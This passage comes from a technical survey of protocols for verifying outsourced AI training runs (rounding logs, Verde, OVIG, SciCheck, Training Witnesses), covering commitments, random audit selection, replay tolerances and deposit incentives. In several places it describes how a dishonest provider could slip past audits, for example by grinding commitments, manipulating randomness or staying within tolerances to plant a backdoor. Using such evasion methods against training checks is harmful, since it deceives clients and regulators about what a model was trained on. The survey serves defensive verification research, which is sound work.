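| Provider's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the verifier had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

Most of the storage saving comes from packing five entries into each byte, which works because five three-way choices have 243 combinations and a byte has 256 possible values. Even so, the log of one ResNet-50 step is about as large as the model's weights. The whole run has about 78,000 steps, so its logs would take up roughly 7.5 terabytes, even though the network and image dataset are small. The method suits language models better because they have many weights relative to the number of values they compute in a step.

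For ResNet-50, the verifier needed only about 25 of the log's 456 million entries, but the provider can't tell in advance which ones. With coarser rounding, to 27 or 26 bits, fewer values fall near a rounding boundary, and the verifier had nothing to correct in the measured steps. Accuracy did not change, although training took longer.

A dishonest provider could also use the log to steer the result. If n values lie close to a boundary, it can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models, all of which the verifier would reproduce. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Their argument assumes that the verifier copies the provider's choice only for values near a boundary. Their published correction rule compares only directions, so the verifier should also check that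 its own value lies near the boundary before copying the choice.

### Finding the first disagreement

The provider hashes its weights at regular intervals and puts the hashes into a Merkle tree. The verifier repeats the run and builds its own tree. If the roots match, the two runs agree at every checkpoint. Otherwise, the two parties search for the first checkpoint where the runs differ.

Suppose a run has eight checkpoints and the provider cheated between the fifth and the sixth. The verifier first compares the two values below the root. The left one, which covers checkpoints 1 to 4, matches, so the first difference must be on the right. The value for checkpoints 5 and 6 differs, so the search continues below it. The hashes of checkpoint 5 match, so checkpoint 6 is the first that differs. Each round halves the range, so the search takes three rounds for eight checkpoints and ten for 1,024.

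The judge then only has to repeat the training between checkpoints 5 and 6. This protects both sides. A verifier can't simply assert that the provider cheated, and a provider that refuses to reveal a value in its tree within the time limit fails the audit.

The search reduces the judge's work, but the verifier still has to repeat the entire run. In an audit by sampling, the verifier would repeat only the selected segments. If the provider disputed a failed replay, the two sides could use the same search within that segment. They would each hash their weights after every step, find the first step where the hashes differ, and give the judge only that step.

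### Verde: from one step to one operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work further. The client gives the same training job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client itself, decides between them. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all are dishonest, the referee will accept one of their false results.

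The first phase finds the disputed training step. Hashing a large model after every step takes too long (about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion weights on Arun and colleagues' test machine), so the providers save only a few checkpoints at first. In a run of 8,000 steps, for example, each could save one every 400 steps. The referee compares the 20 hashes from each side and finds the first pair that differs. The providers repeat the 400 steps leading up to that pair, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. They then repeat the 20 steps leading up to the first difference among the new hashes, and hash the model after each step. In total they repeat 420 steps, or about 5% of the run. The providers send all the hashes of a round at once instead of using binary search, because a hundred hashes take up hardly any space and fewer rounds save time.

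With 100 checkpoints per round, the repeated work falls to about 1%, but storing the weights of the eight-billion-weight model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. Storing the optimizer's averages as well would roughly triple both storage figures.

The second phase finds the disputed operation within the step. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each provider lists every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash from the first phase is the root of a Merkle tree over this list, so a provider can't change its list after the dispute starts. The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ and examines how they differ.

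- If they name different operations or connections, the referee checks which one matches the client's model.
- If the inputs differ, the referee checks which one matches the agreed starting checkpoint or the output of an earlier operation that both sides accept.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee carries out that operation itself.

Even in the last case, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model requires.

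The protocol depends on honest providers getting identical results on different hardware. Verde therefore includes RepOps, a library of operations that always add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, since they don't affect one another, but within each entry it always adds the products from first to last. This leaves part of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer training took than with Nvidia's standard library:

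| Task | T4 GPU | A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | 258% | 312% |
| Training Llama-1B | 374% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B | not reported | 126% |

In the best case, training took 1.67 times as long, and the client also had to pay for at least two complete runs. These comparisons all use 32-bit arithmetic. Most developers now train at lower precision, which is faster, so they would probably notice a larger slowdown.

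Compared with rounding logs, RepOps needs no extra storage, works in principle at low precision, and doesn't rely on differences between GPUs staying small. In 2025, however, it supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider. Arun and colleagues mistakenly say the earlier GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion weights instead of 117 million, which makes the rounding logs look more compact than they are.

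### Replaying one step of a run on 48 chips

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since extended RepOps to many GPUs. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat a training step on a single Nvidia GPU, ordinary processor or Apple computer and get exactly the same result.

Exact replay requires the same order of additions across the whole cluster as well as on each GPU. The device processes the 48 GPUs' shares one at a time and adds up their gradients in the same pairs as the cluster did. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the data set, so it stays the same however many GPUs take part. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. RepOps also standardizes smaller details, such as whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds,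 and whether it treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero.

The run took 80,957 steps over 27.8 days of training. Engineering problems split it into seven parts, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of repeated steps to confirm that each restart followed the original path.

On the full cluster, the reproducible version was 5.2 times slower than the same model in ordinary PyTorch, excluding hashing. Hashing took about six seconds per step, which raised the slowdown to about 6.7 times in the released run, where the model was hashed after every step. A provider that committed every hundred steps would avoid nearly all of the hashing time. Donaghy and colleagues also used 8-bit arithmetic to speed up training, and the model's final error was slightly higher than that of an ordinary 16-bit run.

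At the speed they measured on one machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and about 2.4 years to check the whole run. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. A thousand H100s could complete the audit in less than a day. Until volunteers have checked every step, though, the audit covers only a sample, and a few poisoned examples in an unchecked step may be enough to create a backdoor.

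These are the developer's own measurements, and Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary. An error in the library would affect the provider and the volunteers in the same way, so comparing their hashes would not reveal it.

### Checking runs that use ordinary kernels

A fivefold slowdown is hard to justify for a large training run, and some researchers want to avoid changing the provider's software. Badash and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the rounding-log method, have the verifier imitate the provider's GPU. They worked out how several Nvidia chips add and round, and wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs' results in all 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The provider's training doesn't slow down, and the provider only has to say which GPU it used. So far the program reproduces only matrix multiplication. Complete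 training runs also need operations such as attention, and the researchers would have to work out separately how those are implemented.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that exact agreement is the wrong goal, because it means giving up the manufacturers' fast software. They accept the output of each operation if it lies within an error range that they measured on several GPUs. This range is 100 to 1,000 times narrower than the worst case that floating-point rules allow. None of their attacks succeeded, and the method added only 0.3% to the running time of a model with eight billion weights. Their tests covered models producing outputs, where an error does not persist beyond the answer. The result is less reassuring for training, because a small permitted error carries over into every later step.

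The verifier can sometimes avoid the hardware problem. If both sides have the same type of GPU and the same software, ordinary deterministic settings may be enough. In *Training Witnesses*, a sealed program instead replays updates on the provider's own machine.

### What exact replay means for a trigger

A trigger computed from the weights must use the exact bytes that the provider committed to, not the verifier's replayed weights. The trigger value comes from a hash, so a one-bit difference in the weights produces an unrelated value. Suppose a run has 1,000 epochs and an audit rate of 1%, and each side computes the trigger from its own slightly different copy of the weights. Each would select about ten epochs, but any given epoch would have only a 0.01% chance of being on both lists, so the lists would usually share no epochs even if both sides were honest. The verifier would also have to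 replay the whole run to determine which epochs to audit.

The rule still applies when replay is exact. If a segment is false, the verifier's replay produces a state the provider never committed to, and that state's trigger value can't be used to determine the provider's obligations. The parties also need to agree on the file format in advance, because saving the same weights in a different order or at a different precision changes the hash. Even replacing zero with minus zero changes it, since the two differ by one bit although they compare as equal.

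If the parties use rounding logs, the commitment to each epoch should also cover its log. Otherwise the provider could wait until the trigger selects a segment and then write a log that leads to the weights it wants. The provider also has to keep each segment's log until it knows whether the trigger has selected that segment.

Exact replay can save storage, however, because a provider can delete a checkpoint and later recreate it with the same hash. In a run of 1,000 epochs, it could keep every twentieth checkpoint and retrain from the nearest earlier one for each epoch the trigger selects. With ten selected epochs, it would repeat about a tenth of the run. The provider could then wait until the end of training to learn the selection without storing all 1,000 checkpoints.

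How much exact replay helps the verifier depends on the kind of cheating it wants to catch. If an approximate replay exposes half of all falsified segments, switching to exact replay improves the odds of detection about as much as doubling the audit rate. With ten falsified segments and an audit rate of 1%, the chance of detection rises from 4.9% to 9.6%. Doubling the audit rate means replaying another 1% of the run, which takes far less computation than making the whole training run five times slower. But if the provider keeps a change within the tolerance, approximate replay won't expose it at any audit rate, so the verifier needs exact replay.

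Neither kind of replay tests segments that the trigger does not select, even if the verifier can reproduce every selected segment bit for bit.

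## OVIG and SciCheck: commitments combined with later public randomness

Two protocols from 2026 choose which segments to replay using a random value that becomes public only after the provider has committed to the segments. *OVIG* uses one such value, after training, to draw all the segments for the audit. SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses a new value after each pass over the data.

### How OVIG draws its sample

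*OVIG* is for clients who pay an outside service to adapt an existing model. The client first publishes the whole task: the starting model, the data, the training settings, the random seeds, the order of the batches, the length of a segment, and how much an honest replay may differ from the original. The model and data are too large for a blockchain, so the client records only their Merkle roots there. The task determines every training step in advance, and the later random value has no effect on the training.

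The provider trains the model and saves the state at the end of each segment. It then publishes one Merkle root for the finished model and another for the ordered list of saved states. The list must begin with the declared starting model and end with the delivered one, and neighbouring segments share a state, so the segments form one continuous run.

Once both roots are on the blockchain and the later value is out, anyone can compute the seed for the audit:

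```
seed = H("audit" ‖ model root ‖ state root ‖ later value)
```

The later value can be the hash of a subsequent block or the output of a randomness beacon. A public procedure turns the seed into a list of distinct segments. For a run of a million steps with 2,000 steps per segment, an audit fraction of 5% selects 25 of the 500 segments.

The word "audit" is a fixed label that keeps this seed separate from other values the protocol derives from the same roots. The two roots tie the selection to one run. Without them, the protocol would select the same segment numbers for every run audited with the same later value.

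Without the later value, the provider could try slightly different false states until the selection missed every falsified segment. If 50 of the 500 segments were falsified, about one attempt in 15 would succeed.

### Which later value to use

The provider must also be unable to influence the value, and blockchains don't always guarantee this. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) analyses the random value built into the Ethereum blockchain. Participants take turns to add blocks, and each block changes the value in a way that only its producer can calculate beforehand. Someone who has the last k turns before the value becomes final can add or skip each block, and so choose among 2ᵏ results. Suppose a dishonest provider works with a participant who has the last two turns, and each possible value has a 95% chance of exposing the provider. The chance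 that all four values would expose the provider is about 81%, so the provider's chance of escaping rises from 5% to about 19%.

The beacon drand leaves no such choice unless a set number of its servers collude, because each round has only one valid value. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand to sample from data that the owner can't publish in full, such as secret test questions for AI models. The owner names the current drand round in its signed commitment and sends the commitment to several independent servers. The value from two rounds after the named one, due between three and six seconds after signing, selects the sample. These servers refuse any commitment that arrives less than a second before that value is due.

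Naming the round in advance gives all servers the same selection, no matter when the message reaches each of them. In tests with three servers, Karamuk and colleagues found no disagreement between servers on 807 accepted submissions. When each server instead used the next round after it received the message, a one-second delay between the first and last server to receive it led to different selections in a third of trials.

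*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* uses random numbers from several verifiers instead of a beacon. After the provider posts its hashes, each verifier announces a number, and the combined numbers determine the sample. But the last verifier to announce can see the other numbers first and pick one that suits the provider, so the verifiers should commit to their numbers before any are announced.

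### Comparing gradients instead of weights

To allow for rounding differences, earlier protocols measured the distance between the replayed and the committed weights. *OVIG* compares how the model would learn next from each of them:

1. The verifier replays the segment from the committed starting state.
2. It calculates the gradient at its own final weights and at the committed final weights, using the same batch of data.
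3. For each trained weight, it takes the difference between the two gradients, both in absolute terms and relative to their size.
4. It sorts the differences and reads them off at 23 percentile levels, from the 1st to the 100th.
5. It accepts the segment only if every reading is within the published limit.

Unlike a distance between weights, the gradient reflects how a change to the weights affects the model's error, which can differ greatly between two equally large changes. The 23 readings also help expose a change to a small group of weights, which can be too small to notice in a single overall distance but still shows up in the highest percentiles.

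To set the limits, the client or an independent service trains honestly for a short stretch and replays it on many types of GPU. It records the largest difference for each weight, calculates percentiles of these maxima, and triples them as a safety margin. *OVIG* calibrated its limits on nine Nvidia models and one from AMD. Yao and colleagues had earlier combined percentile limits with a committee vote to settle disputes over single operations in a model's output.

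Sorting the differences for millions of weights takes time, so the verifier can check a random subset. For a block of 24.9 million weights, sampling 200,000 cut this calculation from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds and gave almost the same limits. The sample is drawn after the provider has committed, so the provider can't confine a change to the unchecked weights.

### What the tests show about opened segments

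*OVIG* reports tests on a language model with four billion weights (Qwen3-4B), an image classifier, a text classifier and an image generator. The provider usually trained only a small part of each model, such as a single block of 24.9 million weights in Qwen3-4B.

Even without the safety margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With the margin, they rejected 0.055% on average when the testers reused them for a different data set, GPU or configuration. The highest rate was 1.1%, after a change of data set.

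These rates apply to single segments, and an honest provider loses its payment if even one segment is rejected. If the committee checks 25 segments and each has a 0.1% chance of a false rejection, an honest provider fails the audit about 2.5% of the time. At 1.1% per segment, it fails 24% of the time. *OVIG*'s economic calculations assume a false rejection rate of 0.5% for the whole audit, so a client should recalibrate the limits for each new kind of job.

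In the first attacks, the provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, trained at lower precision than it declared, or altered the input data. The differences exceeded the limits in every altered segment, in most cases by a factor of more than a thousand.

A harder test used a provider that knows the limits and stays just inside them. The test used 100 examples on which the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. The provider mixed into the updates a gradient that pushed the model towards its second choice, as strongly as each checking method allowed. With no check, the attack changed 86 of the 100 answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in the two classifiers, but it changed none under *OVIG*'s limits.

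Other checks did worse on the same attack. In Qwen3-4B, a limit on the distance between weights stopped the attack when each segment was one step long, but allowed it to change every answer when segments were 2,000 steps long. The memorization test of Choi and colleagues, as implemented in *OVIG*, let through 86 changes, the same number as with no check. However, the main attack lasted only 100 steps, so the tests do not show how much small permitted changes might add up over a million steps.

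These results concern only segments that the committee replays. In a separate experiment without any check, manipulating 100 steps was enough to change one chosen answer, and attacks on ten such answers changed the image classifier's accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. If those 100 steps were consecutive, they would fit within one segment of 2,000 steps, and a 5% audit would skip that segment 95% of the time.

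### Costs and assumptions of the committee

For a million training steps on the block of 24.9 million weights, *OVIG* calculates that saving the state after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Saving it every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 gibibytes, and each committee member receives about a tenth of that in a 5% audit.

Almost all of the saving comes from the longer segments. The total is small because the provider trains few weights and uses an optimizer that keeps no running averages. AdamW keeps two running averages per weight, so using it would triple the storage. If the provider trained all four billion weights at the same precision, the weights alone would take about 8 terabytes.

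A 5% audit by five members adds 14.3% to the computation of an unverified run, according to the published figures. If each member repeats 5% of the steps, the committee repeats 25% in total, so that figure holds only if replaying a step takes little more than half as long as training it. If verifiers replay at the original speed, the overhead would be about 25%.

Each member replays the selected segments independently, and the majority decides. Three dishonest members out of five can therefore pass a false run or fail an honest one. *OVIG* assumes an honest majority and leaves the choice of members to existing methods. It also assumes that whoever calibrates the limits is honest, since overly loose limits would let false segments pass.

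The provider has to keep every saved state until the audit is over. It also has no privacy during a dispute, because the committee needs the training data and the selected states to replay a segment. A hospital adapting a model to patient records, for instance, couldn't use the protocol in this form.

Anyone can recompute which segments the seed selected, but checking the verdict requires the states. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) objects that in an earlier protocol, where the provider sends its states directly to the verifiers, people who look at the record later have to trust the verifiers' decision. To avoid this, the provider or the committee would have to keep the opened states available after the vote.

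### SciCheck's draw after each pass

Nguyen and colleagues divide each run into segments of 50 steps. At the end of each pass over the data, the provider builds a Merkle tree over the pass's checkpoints and the list of batches, and records the root in a shared ledger. The hash of the next block then determines which segments of that pass are selected. The provider keeps those segments and deletes the others, so it never has to store more than one full pass plus the segments selected from earlier passes.

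Their experiments used three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights each: a classifier for particle-physics data, a cat-versus-dog image classifier, and a network that reconstructs handwritten digits. Each run lasted 25 passes, and the verifier replayed ten segments. Checking them took between 0.3 and 1.4 seconds.

The replays caught every run in which the provider had flipped the signs of gradients or corrupted the data, because both attacks affected every segment. Fabricated runs were harder to catch. In these, the provider stopped training early and submitted its last genuine checkpoint for all the remaining segments. The results are close to what the sampling formula predicts:

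| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass | Measured to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure comes from the image classifier, where the verifier passed 22 of 45 runs that were 10% fabricated. In 21 of them, the draw missed the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier replayed a segment in which the provider had stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps. The tolerance was wide enough to accept it because this network's results varied more between replays. To catch 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated, the verifier would need to replay 29 segments instead of ten.

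Nguyen and colleagues also have the verifier train a reference model and use it to screen the provider's reported gradient statistics. Full verification therefore takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as repeating the run. But replays alone did as well as the full procedure on two of the networks and slightly better on the image classifier, where the screening added false alarms. Dropping the screening would remove most of the need for a reference model, though the verifier would still have to train a few honest segments to set the tolerance.

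At 300,000 weights, drawing after each pass reduced the provider's peak storage as follows:

| Network | Every checkpoint kept | Draw after each pass |
|---|---|---|
| Particle-physics classifier | 2,312 MB | 140 MB |
| Image classifier | 292 MB | 60 MB |
| Digit network | 697 MB | 74 MB |

The image classifier saves least because its run has only 83 segments, and the ten drawn ones make up about an eighth of them.

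Nguyen and colleagues did not test later randomness in their experiments. They drew all ten segments at the start of each run and did not implement the ledger. The results therefore don't cover a provider that watches the draws and starts cheating after the last one.

### Selecting once or repeatedly

The timing of the selection affects both storage and delay. The figures below are approximate and assume a model with 70 billion weights, a run of 1,000 segments and an audit of about ten of them.

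| When the later value selects segments | Approximate peak storage | When the audit can first expose a false segment |
|---|---|---|
| After every segment | 22 TB | Right after that segment |
| After every 100 segments | 117 TB | At the end of its group |
| After training | 980 TB | After training |

Repeated selection also lets a client stop a bad run early. If a check fails after the third of 25 passes, the client doesn't have to pay for the other 22. But the client and provider depend on the ledger or beacon throughout the run, and the provider must be ready to open checkpoints at any time. Selecting once takes one public value and one round of disclosures.

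The time of the commitment matters as well as the time of the selection. *OVIG*'s provider publishes nothing until training is over, so until then it can rewrite early parts of the history. For example, it might decide near the end to conceal a data source and retrain the early segments without it. SciCheck's roots fix each pass soon after it happens. A protocol could also commit during training and select only at the end, as Xia and colleagues do. This fixes the history early and prevents the provider from knowing the selection until training ends, but the provider must store everything that might be selected.

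The gap between commitment and selection can be very short, as long as the commitment reaches the ledger or the servers before the random value appears. A gap of a few seconds or minutes adds almost nothing to a run that lasts for days. A longer gap gives slow messages more time to arrive, but with repeated selection it also means storing more checkpoints.

Once the value is public, the provider could hide an unlucky commitment, blame a network fault and start again. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the parties agree beforehand on a name for the commitment and on the servers that must register it. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name. After the selection, the verifier retrieves the registered commitment directly from the servers, and the audit must use it. The drawback is that a genuine server failure can also cause the audit to fail.

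### When cheating does not pay

With 25 of 500 segments selected, a provider that falsifies a single segment escapes 95% of the time. *OVIG* therefore requires a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails the audit. Let R be the client's payment, L the deposit, S what the provider saves by cheating, and V any private gain from a false run that passes. The audit exposes cheating with probability p and wrongly fails an honest provider with probability η. Honest training has the higher expected profit if

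(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

The left side is the extra loss a cheating provider can expect, and the right side is the gain. If p is no larger than η, no deposit can deter cheating, because raising it hurts honest providers at least as much as dishonest ones.

Suppose the client pays $10,000 for a run that costs the provider $6,000, and η is 0.5%. The provider might skip some of the work to save money, or plant a backdoor for someone who will pay $50,000.

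| What the provider does | Share of segments audited | Chance of exposure | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips 50 of 500 segments, saving $600 | 5% | 93% | None |
| Falsifies one segment for $50,000 | 5% | 5% | $1.05 million |
| Falsifies one segment for $50,000 | 50% | 50% | $40,500 |

Skipping work is rarely profitable, because it saves little compared with the payment the provider risks losing. Under the payoff formula in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, checking even one random stage can be enough to deter it. If a run has 1,000 stages, skipping one saves a thousandth of the training cost but creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole payment. The payment is larger than the training cost for any job worth taking, so the provider loses money on average. This assumes that a check always exposes a skipped stage.

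The backdoor is much harder to deter. Few services could put up a million-dollar deposit for a $10,000 job, and with half the segments audited, a committee of five would do 2.5 times as much training as the provider. For its million-step example, *OVIG* publishes far lower deposits of $493 for a 5% audit and $2,436 for a 1% audit. These match a saving of about $24 divided by the audit fraction, plus the committee's fee, so they seem to leave out both private gain and false rejections. Including *OVIG*'s 0.5% allowance for false rejections would double the deposit for the 1% audit.

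The committee members also need an incentive to do the replays. If deposits deter all cheating, every replay succeeds, so a member can save computation by voting to accept without replaying anything. Once enough members do this, cheating becomes safe again. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* proves that no payment scheme can prevent this if members report only "success" or "fail" and replaying requires computation.

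Its solution is to have the provider train some of the stages, a fifth in the experiments, with one of two alternative random seeds, and commit in secret to which stages these are. A member earns a bonus for naming the alternative seed correctly, but loses money on average by guessing. Training with these seeds is just as valid, so the provider wastes no work.

But this also lets a dishonest provider claim that it trained a false stage with one of the alternative seeds. A member who finds that the normal seed doesn't fit will test only one alternative before naming a seed. With five honest members, the vote exposes a checked false stage only half the time. If two of the five collude with the provider, the chance falls to one in eight, and the committee has to check four times as many stages to compensate.

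## Training Witnesses: a trigger computed from each committed update

*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, uses a sealed program on the provider's machine to hash a record of each training update. The hash determines immediately whether the program repeats that update, so the system needs no outside random value during training. With *OVIG* and SciCheck, the provider has to keep its checkpoints until such a value arrives. Of the systems researchers have built, *Training Witnesses* is the closest to a trigger computed from the committed weights.

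Each segment here is a single update, and the provider doesn't disclose the selected updates. The sealed program replays them itself while the weights and the batch are still in memory. The verifier receives a certificate, a signed chain of short records, and can check it on one core of an ordinary processor. Liu and Sharma wrote the system for researchers who publish results that few readers can afford to reproduce. They also set up a public leaderboard whose server checks the certificates as they arrive from training runs.

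### One update from start to finish

The certificate opens with a root record. It contains a random number for the session (a nonce), a timestamp, the settings, hashes of the starting state and the training program, and the first of the keys that verify later records. The sealed program then adds a record for every update:

```
before = fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and batch
         (the provider trains on the batch)
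after  = fingerprints of the new weights and new optimizer state
y      = PRNG(H(nonce ‖ previous record ‖ before ‖ after))

replay the update if y ≤ p
```

PRNG is a pseudorandom generator that turns the hash into a number from 0 to 1, and p is the audit rate, 1% in the main tests. Besides the inputs shown, the hash function takes secret material that the sealed program never reveals to the provider, so the provider can't test several results in advance.

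To check a selected update, the program restores the starting state, runs the agreed training function on the recorded batch and compares the result with what the provider committed. It compares the optimizer state in full, but only a fingerprint of the weights. It then picks one weight at random and writes the provider's value and the replayed value into the certificate.

The training function needs a size limit, because a provider could otherwise hide a whole forbidden data set inside it and train on that data without listing it in any batch. Liu and Sharma therefore export the function as a self-contained compiled program, which JAX and PyTorch (the two main software libraries for training) can already produce. The sealed program measures and signs the size of the compiled function, and uses that same compiled copy for every replay.

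A replay needs the state from before the update, which training normally overwrites. Because a second copy of everything would take too much GPU memory, the program copies the optimizer state to the computer's main memory during each update and recovers the old weights by subtracting the change from the new ones. Rounding can make the recovered weights slightly inexact, especially for a weight that was near zero before a much larger change.

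Copying can also take place less often. If the program copies the state every N updates and replays from the last copy, the average extra time per update is

a/N + ½·b·p·(N − 1)

where a is the time to copy the state and b the time to replay one update. If the two take equally long and p is 1%, the best interval is about 14 updates, and the extra time falls to about a seventh of what copying after every update takes.

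Longer replays also change the chance of detection because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a replay over several steps fails if any step is false. A false update in a stretch of 14 is therefore exposed if the trigger selects it or any later update in the stretch. For a false update at a random position, the chance of exposure rises from 1% to about 7%. But a provider that knows when the program copies the state can put the false update last, where the chance is still 1%.

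### Sketching the weights

Hashing every weight after every update would slow training badly, as it did in Donaghy and colleagues' run. Liu and Sharma instead hash what they call a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights.

The program multiplies each row of a neural network's weight matrices, entry by entry, by several fixed lists of numbers called directions, and adds up the products for each direction. These sums make up the row's sketch. The directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and they are at right angles to one another. If a row contains the weights 3, 1, 4 and 1, and the only direction is (½, ½, ½, ½), the sketch is 4.5. Changing a single weight always changes this sketch, but raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves it at 4.5.

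With more directions, a change must meet more conditions to go undetected. Liu and Sharma draw the directions at random and prove that, with l directions, any change to a row that leaves its sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 weights. With 21 directions, that is at least 22 of the weights in a 2,048-weight row.

GPUs do this kind of multiplication efficiently, and the weights are already in their memory. With about one direction for every hundred weights in a row, the sketch of a billion-weight model has around ten million numbers, so much less data has to leave the GPU and be hashed.

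The directions must stay fixed and appear in the certificate so that the verifier can later calculate the sketch of a released model. A dishonest provider can therefore read them and work out which changes the sketch can't detect. The randomly chosen weight in each replay is meant to catch these changes. If the provider altered every weight, any choice will expose it, but if it altered only 22 weights in one row of a large model, the program will almost certainly pick an unaltered one.

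The verifier may also use different hardware, so rounding can make its copy of the sketch slightly different. The tests counted two sketches as different when their values differed by more than about one part in 100,000. Even a smaller difference would change a hash of the sketch, so the comparison has to use the numbers themselves or round them coarsely before hashing. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Liu and Sharma address the effect of rounding only in their experiments.

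### Fingerprints for the optimizer state and the data

The verifier never has to recompute the fingerprint of the optimizer state, so the sealed program can use secret random numbers for it. For every number xᵣ in the state, it draws a random odd multiplier aᵣ and a second random number bᵣ, and calculates

h = Σ aᵣ · [xᵣ ⊕ (r·aᵣ + bᵣ)]  mod 2³²

The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of xᵣ wherever the number after it has a one, and "mod 2³²" means keeping the last 32 bits of the sum. Suppose two states differ in at least one number. Flipping the same bits in both versions of that number leaves their lowest differing bit in the same place. Multiplying by a random odd number then gives a difference that is equally likely to be any of at least two values. At most one of those values can cancel the differences elsewhere in the state, so the two fingerprints match with probability at most one half.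 Twenty rounds with fresh random numbers reduce this probability to about one in a million.

The argument works only if each xᵣ fits into 31 bits. A change in the 32nd bit alone would shift the sum by exactly 2³¹, whatever the multiplier, so two such changes would always cancel. Liu and Sharma therefore convert every number to 31 bits and assume that no two different numbers convert to the same value. This assumption can't hold for all ordinary 32-bit numbers, because there are almost twice as many of them as there are 31-bit values. AdamW's average of recent gradients can be positive or negative, and developers commonly store it as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

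For the data, the program records a secure hash of each item, which goes into the trigger, and a series of shorter fingerprints for searching. These cover every run of L consecutive tokens. The fingerprint of one window is

d₁·a^(L−1) + d₂·a^(L−2) + … + d_L  mod q

where d₁ to d_L are the tokens' numbers, a is a fixed base and q a large prime. With a base of 10 and windows of three, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 give 314 and then 141 (before the remainder). The second follows from the first by dropping the 3, shifting the rest and adding the 1, so the program can move along a text quickly.

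To check whether the model was trained on a text, someone calculates the text's fingerprints and looks for them in the certificate. If none appear, and the certificate is genuine, the exact text was not in the training data. Few earlier methods can show that data were absent. But the search finds only exact matches of L tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase or a translation. Anyone who already has a document can test whether the provider used it, which might deter a company with a confidential data set.

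### One-time keys and released checkpoints

The sealed program signs every record with a new key and never uses the same one twice. It derives the next secret key from a hash of the current one:

next key pair = KeyGen(H(current secret key))

Each record contains the public key for the next record, so the verifier can follow the signatures from the root to the end. If the provider extracts the secret key at update 5,000, it can calculate all the later keys and could forge record 5,000 and every later one. The first 4,999 records stay protected because the provider would have to reverse the hash to get their keys.

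The secret material in the trigger's hash changes with the key, which also limits the trigger to one evaluation per update.

Hashing all of a checkpoint's weights is slow, so the program does it only for checkpoints the provider intends to release. It hashes the weights together with the nonce and the records up to that point, then picks several weights at random and writes their values into the certificate. To check a released model, the verifier computes the model's sketch and looks for it in the certificate, recomputes the full hash, and compares the sampled values. The sketch links the released model to the chain of updates, and the hash prevents the provider from releasing a different model with the same sketch.

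The same system can certify an evaluation. The program records the inputs and the model's outputs the same way it records an update, but the leaderboard does not verify how the provider scored the outputs.

### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness means that the verifier accepts the certificate of an honest run. Soundness has two parts. If every update is valid but the released model doesn't belong to the run, the verifier accepts it with only a negligible probability. If at least k updates are false, it accepts with probability at most εᵏ, where

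ε = 1 − p·(l + 1)/|Θ|

Here |Θ| is the number of weights in the model, and l is the smallest number of directions that the sketch uses for any matrix. The formula combines the chance p that the trigger selects an update with the chance that the randomly chosen weight is among the l + 1 that a hidden change must alter.

The second part guarantees very little for a large model. The table shows what it guarantees for changes that leave the sketch the same, in a model with a billion weights in rows of 2,048, using 21 directions per row and p = 1%.

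| What the provider changes in each false update | Chance of exposure per update | False updates before exposure is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 1% | 300 |
| 22 weights in every row | 1 in 9,300 | 28,000 |
| 22 weights in one row | 1 in 4.5 billion | 14 billion |

The theorem has to cover the last row, even though no training run would ever reach it. Most forms of cheating are much easier to catch. For example, training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state, which the program compares in full. To avoid detection, a provider would have to calculate a separate change, fit it to a few weights in each row, and add it without altering the optimizer's averages. How much harm a provider could do this way is an open question.

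Comparing all the weights in each replay would close this gap. The replay produces a complete set of new weights anyway, and with p = 1% only one update in a hundred would need the comparison. The comparison would need a tolerance if the program recovers the starting weights by subtraction. Sampling more weights would also help and would take less work. A sample of about 280 per replay would detect a change to 22 weights in every row 95% of the time, but would be useless against a change to a single row.

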